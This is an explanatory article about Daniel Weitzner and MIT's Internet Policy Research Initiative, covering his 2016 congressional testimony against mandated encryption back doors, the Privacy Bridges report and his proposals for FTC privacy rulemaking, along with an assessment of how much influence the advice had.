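# Daniel Weitzner's Testimony to Congress and Advice to Governments from MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative

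## Who is Daniel Weitzner, and how does his MIT group reach policymakers?

Daniel J. Weitzner is an American specialist in internet policy and the founding director of the Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). IPRI studies subjects such as privacy, encryption and network security, and takes its findings to governments. Weitzner worked in the White House in 2011 and 2012. Since IPRI began in 2015, he has worked outside government, testifying to Congress about encryption in 2016 and advising agencies and international bodies on privacy and artificial intelligence. The MIT Washington Office also arranges briefings for congressional staff.

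Biographies of Weitzner tend not to separate his work at IPRI from his other jobs. *Daniel Weitzner*, a profile from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), which houses IPRI, covers three decades of his jobs without dating any of them. A reader could easily credit IPRI with things he did as a government official, or as an advocate in the 1990s.

### Career before IPRI

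The National Academy of Public Administration's page *Daniel Weitzner* lists his positions with dates. He was deputy policy director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, from 1991 to 1994. He then helped found the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington advocacy group, and was its deputy director until 1998. In *Statement of Nuala O'Connor*, her testimony to a Senate committee as CDT's president, O'Connor (2018) named him as one of five founders.

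An older biography, reprinted on the technology and government blog E Pluribus Unum, describes Weitzner's argument in those years that parents could protect children with filtering and rating tools of their own choosing, so the government did not need to censor the internet. According to the biography, that argument played a critical role in *Reno v. ACLU*, the 1997 case in which the Supreme Court gave online speech the highest level of constitutional protection.

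In 1998 Weitzner moved to MIT as a research scientist. Until 2006 he also ran policy work at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. He served on Barack Obama's transition team in 2008 and 2009, then spent two years as associate administrator for policy at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In 2011 he became Deputy Chief Technology Officer for Internet Policy in the White House. His last day there was August 3, 2012, according to the Benton Institute's *Weitzner departing White House for MIT*. The National Academy of Public Administration lists his MIT post as unbroken from 1998 to 2020, a period that includes more than three years in which he worked for the administration.

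### The two documents from his government years

MIT's biographies describe Weitzner as "responsible for" two policy documents that predate IPRI, the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and the OECD Internet Policymaking Principles.

The Obama administration published the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights on February 23, 2012. Despite its name it was a policy blueprint with no legal force. As the White House's *We Can't Wait* release set them out, consumers would have seven rights:

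- control over what personal data companies collect and how they use it;
- understandable information about privacy and security practices;
- use of their data only in ways that fit the context in which they gave it;
- secure handling;
- access to their data, and the means to correct it;
- reasonable limits on what companies collect and keep;
- accountability, meaning that companies take measures to make sure they honor the other six.

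The rights were deliberately general. NTIA was to bring companies, privacy advocates and technical experts together to write codes of conduct for particular kinds of business, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was to handle enforcement. The administration also said it would work with Congress on legislation. Weitzner defended this design in July 2012 at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He said Congress should pass the rights into law and the details should come from "tuning them to a particular business context," according to the Benton Institute's *White House Official Call for Broad Regulations on Internet Use*.

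The administration released a draft privacy bill on February 27, 2015, but critics attacked it from every side of the privacy debate, and Congress never passed it. A year later, the New York Times reporter Natasha Singer reported in *Federal Efforts In Data Privacy Move Slowly* that the effort had produced few new controls for consumers and that civil society groups that had backed the plan at first had lost faith in it. When O'Connor testified in October 2018, the United States still had what she called a patchwork of laws for separate sectors. A health insurer had to keep medical information confidential, but the maker of a fitness app holding some of the same information did not.

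The other document was adopted more easily, partly because it required less. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly rich democracies that coordinates economic policy. At a meeting in June 2011, its members' representatives agreed on a communiqué about how governments should make internet policy, and in December the OECD's governing Council turned it into a formal recommendation. Members should "take account of" its 14 principles, which include protecting the free flow of information across borders, making privacy protection more consistent worldwide, and limiting the liability of internet intermediaries, so that a company that only carries other people's content is not legally responsible for all of it. One principle favors voluntary codes of conduct, backed by government enforcement where appropriate, similar to the approach of the Consumer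 Privacy Bill of Rights.

The recommendation is not binding, although the OECD decided to consider it when assessing candidates for membership, according to the Benton Institute's *OECD Calls on Members to Defend Internet Freedoms*. Weitzner and Karen Kornbluh, the US ambassador to the OECD, acknowledged in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Agreement Reached on Internet Policymaking Principles* (2011) that civil society groups could not support the first version, the June communiqué, mainly because of its copyright provisions. CSISAC (2011), the council that represents these groups at the OECD, welcomed the December recommendation because it promised them a part in later decisions, even though the OECD Council had attached the June communiqué as an annex.

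It is safer to call Weitzner a leading official on the OECD principles and the privacy blueprint than to call him "responsible for" them. The Benton Institute's *Principles of Internet Governance* (2012), a notice for a Brookings Institution event, named Kornbluh as the leader of the US effort on the OECD principles and listed Weitzner as a panel moderator. The privacy blueprint grew out of a review that a Commerce Department task force began in 2010. Weitzner was then at NTIA, which is part of that department, so he probably worked on the subject both there and later at the White House, but many other officials worked on it too.

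### How IPRI began, and who paid

On November 20, 2014, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large private donor in California, awarded MIT $15 million over 60 months to set up a "Cybersecurity Policy Initiative," according to its grant record, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2014). Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley received the same amount for their own centers. According to the joint announcement on the foundation's website, MIT was to find ways to measure how large digital systems behave and why their security fails. The announcement compared cybersecurity policy to making environmental policy without being able to measure carbon in the atmosphere.

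MIT launched the initiative on March 12, 2015, with Weitzner as director. Its name was not yet fixed, and MIT News used Hewlett's name while the student reporter Srivastava (2015), in *New cybersecurity initiatives launched*, called it the Cybersecurity and Internet Policy Research Initiative. Both names refer to the same organization, because Hewlett filed a later grant to IPRI under the original title.

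In his talk at the launch, Weitzner illustrated what he thought was missing from policy advice with an example from his White House years, when Congress was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act. The bill would have made internet providers block pirate sites by interfering with the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Eighty-three prominent internet engineers warned in a letter of serious damage. Weitzner respected their intuition, but he pointed out that they had presented no science and no formal model of how the blocking would affect the rest of the internet. IPRI was meant to supply that kind of model.

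IPRI has worked partly by funding research within MIT. In May 2017 it gave $1.5 million to five early-stage projects, according to MIT News' *New funding enables work on Internet policy and cybersecurity for key infrastructure*. In one of them, an economist and a cryptographer planned a system that would let companies pool encrypted data about cyberattacks, so that markets could measure the risk without any company exposing its own records. Slides by Weitzner (2020) count 38 publications and 15 public speeches in 2017 from IPRI, a group with 17 principal investigators. He also argues in them that Congress needs outside help, because 225 of its 535 voting members had a background in law and 201 in business, compared with five in engineering, three in physics and one in chemistry.

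The founding grant was due to run out in late 2019. In June 2021 the Hewlett Foundation added $1 million for 12 months, which it described as bridge funding while IPRI looked for long-term support. By then, according to the foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2021), IPRI was leading work on AI policy for MIT's new Schwarzman College of Computing and had started a program on data, trust and privacy.

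### Accountable systems

Weitzner's technical research concerns what he calls accountable systems. The MIT LIDS profile *Daniel Weitzner* describes this as computational treatment of legal rules and automated auditing of compliance. In other words, a programmer writes a legal rule in a form that software can apply, and the software checks records of how an organization used its data.

In an invented example, a pharmacy may use prescription records to fill prescriptions and bill insurers, but it may use them for marketing only if the customer has agreed. The programmer turns this rule into a test that checks the purpose of each use and, if it was marketing, whether the customer consented before that date. The pharmacy's computers log every use of a record and its purpose. When the marketing department pulls 400 records for a mailing, the software looks up each customer, finds that 12 never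 agreed, and reports those 12 uses and the condition each one broke.

This approach is attractive for privacy law because it focuses on what companies do with data, whereas much existing practice relies on a customer clicking "I agree." But an employee who logs a marketing mailing as "billing" will pass the test, and the rule has to be precise enough to program. The pharmacy rule is precise enough, but the right in the 2012 blueprint to have data used in ways that fit its "context" is much harder to program, because people have to decide what the context was before any software can check it.

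### Three ways to reach a policymaker

Testimony to Congress is the most visible way to reach policymakers. A committee invites witnesses to a hearing, and each normally files written testimony, which the committee publishes with the hearing record. O'Connor's 2018 statement is typical: it gives the date and title of the hearing and makes specific requests, such as giving the FTC power to fine companies for a first privacy violation. Anyone can compare these requests with a later bill. An invitation to testify is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem, since committees often pick witnesses whose views they already know.

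Advisory work for agencies and international bodies is more varied, and so are the records of it. Usually the agency starts the process by appointing someone to a committee, asking for a paper or calling for public comments, though an expert can also write in uninvited. Formal committees that advise US federal agencies generally have to announce their meetings and keep minutes, and published comments carry their authors' names. Private conversations may leave no record, and IPRI has many of them. MIT's catalog entry *Internet Policy Research Initiative* lists closed-door meetings and visits by officials among the group's ordinary methods. Weitzner's slides report 21 "VIP political visitors," including the heads of the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, but do not record what anyone discussed.

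MIT initiates staff briefings itself. Its Washington Office organizes the sessions and invites staff who work for members of Congress and for committees. These staff draft bills and prepare questions for hearings, so a briefing can matter more than its low profile suggests. The public record is usually an agenda or a list of speakers, which shows what MIT offered but very little about what the staff did with it.

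IPRI also reaches policymakers through teaching, though on a smaller scale. In a joint course with Georgetown's law school, engineering and law students draft privacy legislation together, and MIT reports that state legislatures have asked for some of their work.

### What would count as an effect

Claims about influence are easier to judge when the evidence is sorted by how far the advice got:

1. **Heard.** A policymaker received the advice, at a hearing, a meeting or a briefing.
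2. **Cited.** An official document refers to it.
3. **Adopted.** Its content appears in a bill or a rule.
4. **In force.** The bill or rule took effect.

White House staff wrote the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, the president endorsed it, and the administration turned it into a draft bill, but it never became law. An adviser at a university starts with far less official support.

Even when a government's decision matches the advice it received, the advice may not have caused it. The official may have already agreed, cited an expert to support a decision already made, or taken the same idea from other people. For example, House leaders shelved the piracy bill in January 2012 after the engineers' letter, but also after the White House had objected to the domain name provision and after Wikipedia and thousands of other sites had gone dark for a day in protest. Nobody can say with confidence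 how much the letter contributed.

In his slides, Weitzner wrote that IPRI "was able to sway the conversation" about whether governments should have a built-in way to read encrypted data. He listed four congressional testimonies, which show that Congress heard the group's advice, and references in US and European government reports, which show that officials cited it. He also quoted senior officials who opposed mandatory back doors. These officials agreed with the group, but none of the quoted passages mentions IPRI or MIT.

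The influence of IPRI's advice on encryption is also hard to trace, because its researchers were advising governments against a mandate. If such advice succeeds, there is no bill to inspect, and the outcome looks the same as if Congress had been too divided to act. The best evidence would then be a legislator or staff member saying on the record that the advice had changed their mind. When a law does pass, the best evidence would be wording that appears in the adviser's testimony and in no earlier proposal.

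## What did he tell Congress about encryption in 2016, and what followed?

On April 19, 2016, Weitzner testified under oath to a House subcommittee that Congress should not force technology companies to build back doors for lawful government access to encrypted data, known as "exceptional access." No other testimony by him to Congress from his years at IPRI has been found. His 2020 slides list four congressional testimonies, but these may include appearances by colleagues.

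Two months before the hearing, a federal magistrate judge had ordered Apple to help the FBI get data from an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. iPhones run only system software that carries Apple's cryptographic signature, and the FBI wanted Apple to sign a special version that would let investigators in. Apple resisted. The FBI then found another way into the phone, and the case ended without settling the larger dispute.

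The House Energy and Commerce Committee's Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee first heard from the FBI and two police forces. Weitzner sat on a second panel with Apple's general counsel, the president of the security company RSA, and Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania.

### Three technical objections

Weitzner's technical argument came from *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), a paper he wrote with Peter Neumann, Blaze and 12 other security specialists. His written testimony repeats the paper's summary of the three main problems almost word for word. Blaze also recommended the paper to the subcommittee, so two of the four witnesses on the second panel drew on a paper they had written together.

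First, exceptional access would reverse good security practice, especially forward secrecy. A messaging service with forward secrecy deletes each decryption key right after use. If a thief breaks into the server in June and copies the current key, the messages from May stay unreadable because their keys no longer exist. For police to read May's messages in June, somebody would have to keep those keys, and then the thief could steal them too. Neumann and his coauthors also point out that modern systems often use one temporary key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Whoever held that key for surveillance could presumably also forge messages.

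The second is complexity. Every new feature can interact with the others and create a security hole, and hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have to add and test this one. Police would normally use it in secret, which would make it harder to test than an ordinary feature.

Third, the keys would attract attackers. A company, police agency or other trusted party would have to store them. Engineers normally protect very valuable keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several people, but police want data quickly, which makes both precautions impractical. The paper's example was the theft of data from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, where one institution's poor security exposed employees of many others. At the hearing, Representative David McKinley said RSA itself had once lost the secret keys behind its remote access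 products, and asked why anyone should trust smaller companies to do better.

Forward secrecy protects messages in transit, so that objection has little bearing on a locked phone like the one in San Bernardino, which stores data its owner wants to keep. The problem of stored keys applies to both messages and phones.

### The evidence he gave

The best historical example in *Testimony of Daniel J. Weitzner* (2016), his written statement, is a flaw called FREAK. In the 1990s, US rules allowed companies to export only products with weakened encryption. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many browsers and websites kept the weak mode so they would still work with older software. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker sitting between a browser and a website could make both use the weak mode and read the traffic. Weitzner wrote that this exposed roughly 12% of the million most visited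 websites, including the federal government's recruitment site, usajobs.gov.

FREAK shows that a weakness required by law can outlast the law by 15 years. It is less direct evidence about exceptional access, because the export rules made the encryption itself easier for anyone to break, whereas an access system could keep the encryption strong and give someone an extra key.

Weitzner's other main figure came from a 2013 study of Android apps by Egele and colleagues. Of 11,748 apps, only 1,421 (12%) used the available cryptographic software correctly. Weitzner argued that good security is already difficult and that regulation would give companies another reason to avoid it. He imagined a start-up deciding whether to encrypt its customers' data, mostly by weighing the cost against the damage a breach would do to its brand. If the law required police access, the start-up could also break the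 law by encrypting in a way that locks the police out, and the easiest way to avoid that risk would be to skip encryption.

This is plausible, but the Android study counted programming mistakes and did not measure how many companies would abandon encryption under a mandate. It better supports the complexity objection, because if 88% of apps misuse standard tools, their developers would probably make mistakes with an access system too. Weitzner also cited Amazon, which had dropped full-disk encryption from its Fire tablets soon after the FBI took Apple to court. He did not know whether Amazon did this because of fear of lawsuits or technical trouble, but argued that his point held either way.

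### Why not extend the wiretap law?

Some officials wanted to extend the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), the 1994 law that requires telephone carriers to make their networks capable of lawful wiretaps. Weitzner called CALEA reasonable for the companies it covered, but gave three reasons why it would not suit internet firms.

One difference is that the carriers already had a regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which could settle what the law required as technology changed. No single agency oversees phone makers, operating systems and apps.

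The carriers also sold much the same service. Congress could therefore specify what a network had to be able to do and let the industry's main standards body work out how. A carrier that followed the standard was presumed to comply. Internet companies, by contrast, often launch products long before anyone has written a standard for them.

CALEA also had the simple goal of preserving the access to voice calls that police had held since the 1960s. A smartphone holds photographs, health readings, bank details and a record of where its owner has been. Congress would first have to decide how much of this data the police should be able to get.

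An American law would reach only some of the encryption people use. Weitzner noted that about three quarters of visitors to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, came from outside the United States. In answer to a question, he also worried that companies would fix security flaws more slowly if every fix first had to pass a check against surveillance rules.

### One phone or a thousand

The FBI had presented the San Bernardino request as involving only one phone. Weitzner asked Congress to imagine the same request repeated ten, a hundred or a thousand times. A few engineers could comply with a single order by writing the software, using it under guard and then destroying it. But to handle a thousand orders, the company would need permanent staff, stored software and a routine for using its most sensitive keys, and any of these could leak.

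A single leak of the software or a key could endanger every customer, and the risk of a leak grows with each order. He put no numbers on that risk, but suppose, for illustration, that each order carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak. With a thousand independent orders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In reality the orders would not be independent, and a company might become more careful or more careless with practice.

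A thousand orders was a realistic number. In the hearing record published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2017), Thomas Galati, intelligence chief of the New York City Police Department, reported that his force had counted 67 Apple devices it could not open over only six months. It also could not open 35 other devices.

### What the police said

Galati's locked Apple phones came from investigations of 44 violent crimes, including 10 homicides. Charles Cohen of the Indiana State Police described a mother and son who were shot dead at home and who both owned newer iPhones. He said they would surely have agreed to a search that might identify their killer, but they could no longer give anyone their passcodes. Cohen thought the danger of lost data was somewhat theoretical, while failed investigations were already hurting people.

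Amy Hess, the FBI's witness, gave a broader measure, saying that the bureau encountered passwords on about 30% of the phones it seized and could not get into them "around 13 percent of that time." That is about 39 of every 1,000 seized phones if she meant 13% of the locked ones, or about 130 if she meant 13% of all seized phones. Neither figure shows how many cases failed because a phone stayed locked, and Galati said that a locked phone did not always prevent an arrest.

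Weitzner told the subcommittee that the police were not exaggerating their problem, but he disagreed about the remedy. Cohen had compared a phone to a safe deposit box, for which the bank holds a second key. Weitzner accepted that banks should be able to open boxes, but with phones, he said, "we're all using the same safe." A stolen key would put everyone at risk, not just the customers of one bank. Representative Morgan Griffith said he had liked the safe deposit analogy and thanked Weitzner for ruining it, then asked Apple whether two separate keys might work. Blaze warned him that the government had tried a split key in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, which it later abandoned.

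### What he wanted Congress to do

Diana DeGette, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that the technology industry had told her only what not to do. Weitzner's written testimony did contain proposals, though most were directions for further work rather than text for a bill. He wanted Congress to:

- give the FBI more resources for digital investigation, as his coauthor Susan Landau had recommended to another House committee in March;
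- study past court orders to learn which kinds of help endangered other users and which did not;
- find out how far metadata, such as the time and place of a message, could replace its content;
- require as much openness as possible about surveillance orders;
- update civil liberties law and write clearer privacy rules for companies.

The last two were meant to rebuild public trust. Weitzner cited a Pew survey in which 65% of Americans wanted stronger limits on government surveillance. He thought people would worry less about both police and companies if the law clearly defined what each could do with their data.

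Weitzner only partly addressed the drawbacks of his investigative proposals. Hess said that breaking into phones case by case was slow and might not work at scale, so Weitzner's own question about a thousand requests also applies to his alternative. Cohen compared using metadata to examining a crime scene by reading the address on the outside of the house. Weitzner thought metadata could be much more informative than that, and cited research that used it to infer people's partners and sexual orientation. If he was right, the police would gain useful evidence, but people would lose a great deal of privacy even if no one broke encryption.

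### Was the first phase of the debate over?

Weitzner titled the first part of his testimony "Phase One of the Debate is Over." He meant that experts and political leaders now agreed that mandatory back doors across the whole infrastructure were a bad idea, and that the debate could move on to particular cases.

He had good grounds on the technical side. In the months since the paper appeared in a journal, he and his coauthors had found only one academic computer scientist who questioned it. That critic, Jaap-Henk Hoepman, accepted most of the argument but said they had not proved that secure access was impossible. Weitzner replied that even if secure access was only very hard to achieve, attempting it was still very risky.

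His evidence of political agreement was weaker. He quoted the US defense secretary, a vice president of the European Commission, and Robert Hannigan, head of Britain's GCHQ, who had said in a talk at MIT that he was not asking for mandatory back doors. But on the day Weitzner testified, Cohen told the same subcommittee that the police needed legislation to help them, and Galati asked for what he preferred to call a front door. Six days earlier, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein had released a draft bill that would have required companies to hand over readable data under a court order. InformationWeek's *Apple, FBI Encryption Debate Continues At Congressional Hearing* (2016) reported that a shared solution was no clearer by the end of the day.

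Hannigan's statement was a poor guide to what his own government would do. By December 2016 Britain had passed a surveillance law that let the government order companies to provide ways around their encryption, as Reason's *House Report* noted. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British customers, after the Washington Post reported that the government had secretly demanded access.

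### The working group's report

Congress came closer to Weitzner's position. In March 2016 the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Judiciary Committee set up a joint group, the House Encryption Working Group. Ten of its members, five from each party, signed its *Encryption Working Group Year-End Report* (2016) on December 20. The report's first observation was that "any measure that weakens encryption works against the national interest." It also found that a US mandate would not stop criminals from using foreign products, and proposed that Congress look into better use of metadata, more technical help for police and rules for lawful hacking.

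Two footnotes in the report cite *Keys Under Doormats*, one on the difficulty of building exceptional access safely and the other on forward secrecy. This is the second of the four levels of evidence, citation of the research in an official document. The report names neither Weitzner nor his testimony, and the paper had 15 authors.

Several of the report's conclusions resemble Weitzner's, but that does not show where they came from. Both his testimony and the report reject a "one-size-fits-all" answer, for example, but so does the FBI's testimony, *Statement of Amy Hess* (2016). The working group had spent six months meeting dozens of people from companies, police forces, intelligence agencies and universities, many of whom would have made the same points. The report was advisory and left any legislation to the next Congress.

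### New designs for access

The Burr-Feinstein draft never became law, but some engineers thought a narrower design might escape the objections. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a system for phones that police already had. Each phone would store its passcode in a form that only the manufacturer could decrypt. Police with a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer and get it back decrypted, and the phone would then permanently disable itself so that nobody could tamper with the evidence.

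Ozzie's design avoids the forward secrecy problem and makes remote mass surveillance difficult, but the manufacturer would still need a vault of keys. Matthew Green, one of Weitzner's coauthors on the 2015 paper, argued that such a vault would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign spies.

Later that year two GCHQ officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, suggested that a messaging service could silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation. The investigator would receive the messages as an extra member of the chat, so nobody would need to weaken the encryption or store a master key. Apple, Google, Microsoft, WhatsApp and dozens of other signatories replied in 2019 that the service would have to deceive users about who was in the conversation, and that users could then no longer trust the checks they use to confirm whom they are talking to.

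Both designs were more specific than what police had asked for in 2016, and *Keys Under Doormats* had called for that kind of detail. Neither design persuaded the main critics. In 2020 three Republican senators again proposed a broad mandate, the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, which never came to a vote. One of them, Marsha Blackburn, had questioned the police witnesses at the 2016 hearing as a House member.

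### Salt Typhoon and the law in 2026

When DeGette asked Galati whether others might exploit an access system, he answered that CALEA "was not abused." But *Keys Under Doormats* had already reported a small number of cases in which foreign states and others had exploited weaknesses connected with wiretap requirements.

A much larger case came to light in October 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into US carriers and might have reached the carriers' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records and copied some information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

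The breach supports the warning about concentrated targets, and it happened at the kind of company for which Weitzner had thought CALEA reasonable. But the agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, so CALEA may not have caused it.

The government's response has mostly concerned carriers' security. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* that the FCC adopted new safeguards and later withdrew them. On September 24, 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which government and industry would write best practices together. Carriers could choose whether to follow them, Starks (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*.

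Congress does not appear to have passed any general requirement for exceptional access to phones or messaging apps. The main proposal in late 2026, the STOP CSAM Act, would instead let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online services that knowingly or recklessly host abuse material or help offenders. According to Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, Senator Josh Hawley announced in July that he had got the act into the Senate version of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

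Supporters expect the threat of lawsuits to make companies protect children better. Civil liberties groups fear that companies will weaken their encryption to reduce the risk of being sued, a concern similar to Weitzner's 2016 argument about the start-up. The House version of the defense bill left this part out, and as of December 5 the two chambers had not published their final text, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026).

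## Whom has he advised on privacy and AI since 2015, and what became of the advice?

Weitzner has advised governments on privacy mainly through a transatlantic report he co-chaired in 2015 and an article he co-wrote for legislators in 2019. The report is the closest he came to an official commission, because a Dutch regulator started the project. On AI, IPRI hosted a meeting of the expert group behind the OECD's 2019 principles, but Weitzner was not a member.

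Weitzner's employment history on the National Academy of Public Administration's website lists no government post after 2012. The page also lists three affiliations that may bring him into contact with officials but are not government appointments. He has been a fellow of the Academy, a nonprofit that studies how government agencies are run, since 2019. He also belongs to the Council on Foreign Relations and holds a senior fellowship at the German Marshall Fund, both private foreign policy organizations.

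The FTC's agenda for a two-day privacy hearing in April 2019 does not list him as a panelist. It is unclear whether he or IPRI has sent written comments to agencies. NTIA alone received about 1,447 comments in 2023 when it asked how to hold AI systems accountable, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023).

### Privacy Bridges

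In 2015 European and American privacy law were diverging, and Jacob Kohnstamm, chairman of the Dutch Data Protection Authority, wanted experts from both sides to look for common ground. Weitzner and Nico van Eijk of the University of Amsterdam chaired a group of 19, and their institutions organized the work. Kohnstamm attended as an observer.

*Privacy Bridges*, the group's report (Abramatic, Bellamy and colleagues, 2015), made ten proposals, none of which required a new law. The group argued that changing the law takes years and that waiting for it can become an excuse for doing nothing. Its first proposal was for the FTC to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities. The two sides would hold regular public talks and use the agreement to coordinate their advice on privacy notices.

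The group also proposed shared standards for removing identifying details from data, and a directory of where people can complain about a foreign website. It wanted companies to handle government demands for data in the same way wherever they came from, and to publish regular reports on those demands. It also wanted better outside checks on whether companies keep their privacy commitments, which is close to Weitzner's research on accountable systems.

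The report came out in September 2015. In October the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor because the agreement, under which many companies sent Europeans' data to the United States, did not protect that data adequately. Later that month the world's privacy commissioners met in Amsterdam to discuss the report. Kohnstamm opened the conference by saying that the court's decision needed a political solution. Weitzner told the delegates that they now had a basis for avoiding such a collapse of trust, but Privacy Laws & Business headlined its article *DPA conference debates transatlantic privacy solutions but fails to find any*.

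The ruling showed the main weakness of avoiding legal change. Even a company with the best possible procedure for answering surveillance demands cannot change which demands a government may lawfully make. The report's modest aims did make it easier for 19 people with different views of the law to agree. Some work on its themes also continued. IViR's *EU-US Privacy Bridges*, the Amsterdam institute's project page, lists a 2017 report on privacy dashboards, which relate to the group's proposal for easier user controls. In May 2018, new EU law replaced the Working Party with the European Data Protection Board.

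### The officials who came to MIT in March 2016

Three of the officials Weitzner cited to Congress in April 2016 had spoken at MIT the month before. IPRI hosted one of them, Robert Hannigan, the director of GCHQ. In *Front doors and strong locks*, Hannigan (2016) thanked Weitzner and IPRI for the invitation and named *Keys Under Doormats* among the key contributions to the debate.

Hannigan's talk included the remark against mandatory back doors that Weitzner quoted to Congress, but Hannigan also said that people applied the term "back door" too widely. He explained that a bill then before Parliament would require companies facing a warrant to provide readable data where this was practicable. On whether doing so would endanger other people's data, he said "it depends." A listener could therefore have learned from the talk that Britain still wanted access to some encrypted messages.

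Robert Hannigan's website credits Weitzner by name with taking the debate forward, including through a workshop at a cryptography conference in 2018. According to the site, the discussion that followed was about exceptional access along the lines Hannigan had proposed. This is unusually direct testimony from a former official, but it is evidence that Weitzner is good at keeping people talking, not that British policy changed.

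The other two officials were US Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker and Andrus Ansip, a vice president of the European Commission, who came on March 11. IPRI probably did not host them, because the Department of Commerce's *First EU-U.S. Innovation and Investment in the Digital Economy Dialogue* (2016) names Pritzker as the host and does not mention Weitzner or IPRI. However, MIT News' *U.S., EU leaders talk Web policy and world economy at MIT* reported that Weitzner moderated the two officials' public conversation and joined a roundtable with companies including Facebook, Google and Spotify.

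Ansip, a former prime minister of Estonia, where many people vote online, gave Weitzner an argument he could use with Congress. Ansip asked how Estonians could trust an election result if they knew the government had a back door into the voting technology. He and Pritzker also discussed Privacy Shield, the replacement for Safe Harbor. Their governments had already published its terms, so the conversation at MIT can hardly have shaped them. Ansip thought its annual review would catch problems early, but in 2020 the EU court struck down Privacy Shield too.

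### How much should a privacy law leave to the FTC?

Weitzner's most detailed advice to legislators on privacy is *Rulemaking and its discontents*, a June 2019 Brookings article he published with Cameron Kerry, a former general counsel of the Commerce Department who had worked with him on the 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. They asked how much of a privacy law Congress should write itself and how much it should leave to rulemaking, in which an agency proposes detailed regulations, takes public comments and issues binding rules.

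Kerry and Weitzner's 2012 plan gave the FTC no rulemaking power, partly for political reasons. Congress had restricted the agency's powers after it tried to limit television advertising to children in the 1970s, and companies would have fought any attempt to extend them. By 2019 even some business groups wanted rules, and Kerry and Weitzner partly changed their position. They wanted Congress to write people's rights into the law itself, and the FTC and state attorneys general to apply those rights case by case, much as courts develop the common law.

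The FTC would fill in technical details through rulemaking. These could include how a company should check the identity of someone who asks to see their data, how quickly it must reply, and which methods of removing identifying details are good enough. Kerry and Weitzner did not say who should define sensitive data. A regulator could update the definition as technology changes, but deciding that data about health or religion deserves extra protection is a political choice that may belong with elected legislators.

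They gave several reasons to keep the FTC's power narrow. Large rulemakings are slow. The FCC's first order under the Telecommunications Act of 1996 ran to 659 pages and involved 166 of its more than 2,000 staff. Rules can also change with each administration, as they had for net neutrality, which concerns whether internet providers may favor some traffic. After almost a decade of new rules and lawsuits, nobody could be sure what the law would be. In long disputes, companies can afford more lawyers than consumer groups can. And a company with a detailed rulebook may treat it as a checklist without asking whether it needs the data.

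They also argued that enforcement was safer from politics than rulemaking, because presidents generally accepted that they should not tell independent agencies which cases to bring. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Rulemaking is no less political as a result, but enforcement now looks less protected from politics than it did in 2019.

The main argument for broad rulemaking power is that a statute can become outdated. According to Brookings' *After 20 years of debate*, the FTC had recommended a privacy law with such a power some two decades earlier, so that the law could evolve with technology. Congress could in principle update a privacy statute itself, but it had failed to pass one in those two decades. A year after Weitzner's article, Kerry, Morris and colleagues wrote in *Bridging the gaps* (2020) that comprehensive legislation appeared stalled,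 even though bills from both parties had much in common.

### Codes of conduct, and the bills of 2022 and 2024

Kerry and Weitzner also wanted to keep the 2012 plan's codes of conduct, which advocacy groups as well as industries could propose. For example, if Congress gave people a right to see their data, patients' groups and fitness app makers might jointly propose a code that lets users download their heart readings within a week. If the FTC approved the code after taking public comments, an app maker that followed it would count as complying with that part of the law, a protection known as a safe harbor.

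Earlier negotiations of this kind had been discouraging. The Commerce Department had convened one on privacy notices in mobile apps, which won support from many participants but not all. Another, on facial recognition, collapsed. Consumer advocates complained that business representatives greatly outnumbered them and had little reason to agree to anything.

A 2016 negotiation about privacy and drones produced a set of voluntary practices. Kerry and Weitzner thought it worked because the Federal Aviation Administration might have imposed its own rules if the talks failed. Their explanation is plausible, though it rests on a single case, and they acknowledged that some civil society groups had stayed away while others had wanted stricter terms. It led to the most original idea in the article, which is that Congress would let the FTC start making rules if the agency found that voluntary standards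 were not protecting consumers. Companies would then have a reason to negotiate seriously. But they could also challenge the FTC's finding in court, which would bring back some of the delay that Kerry and Weitzner wanted to avoid.

Two later bills contained something similar to the codes. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2022, let smaller companies ask the FTC to approve "compliance guidelines." The public could comment, and a company that followed approved guidelines would count as complying with the relevant parts of the law. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 also provided for approved guidelines, but it would only presume that a company following them was complying, and an opponent could try to prove otherwise.

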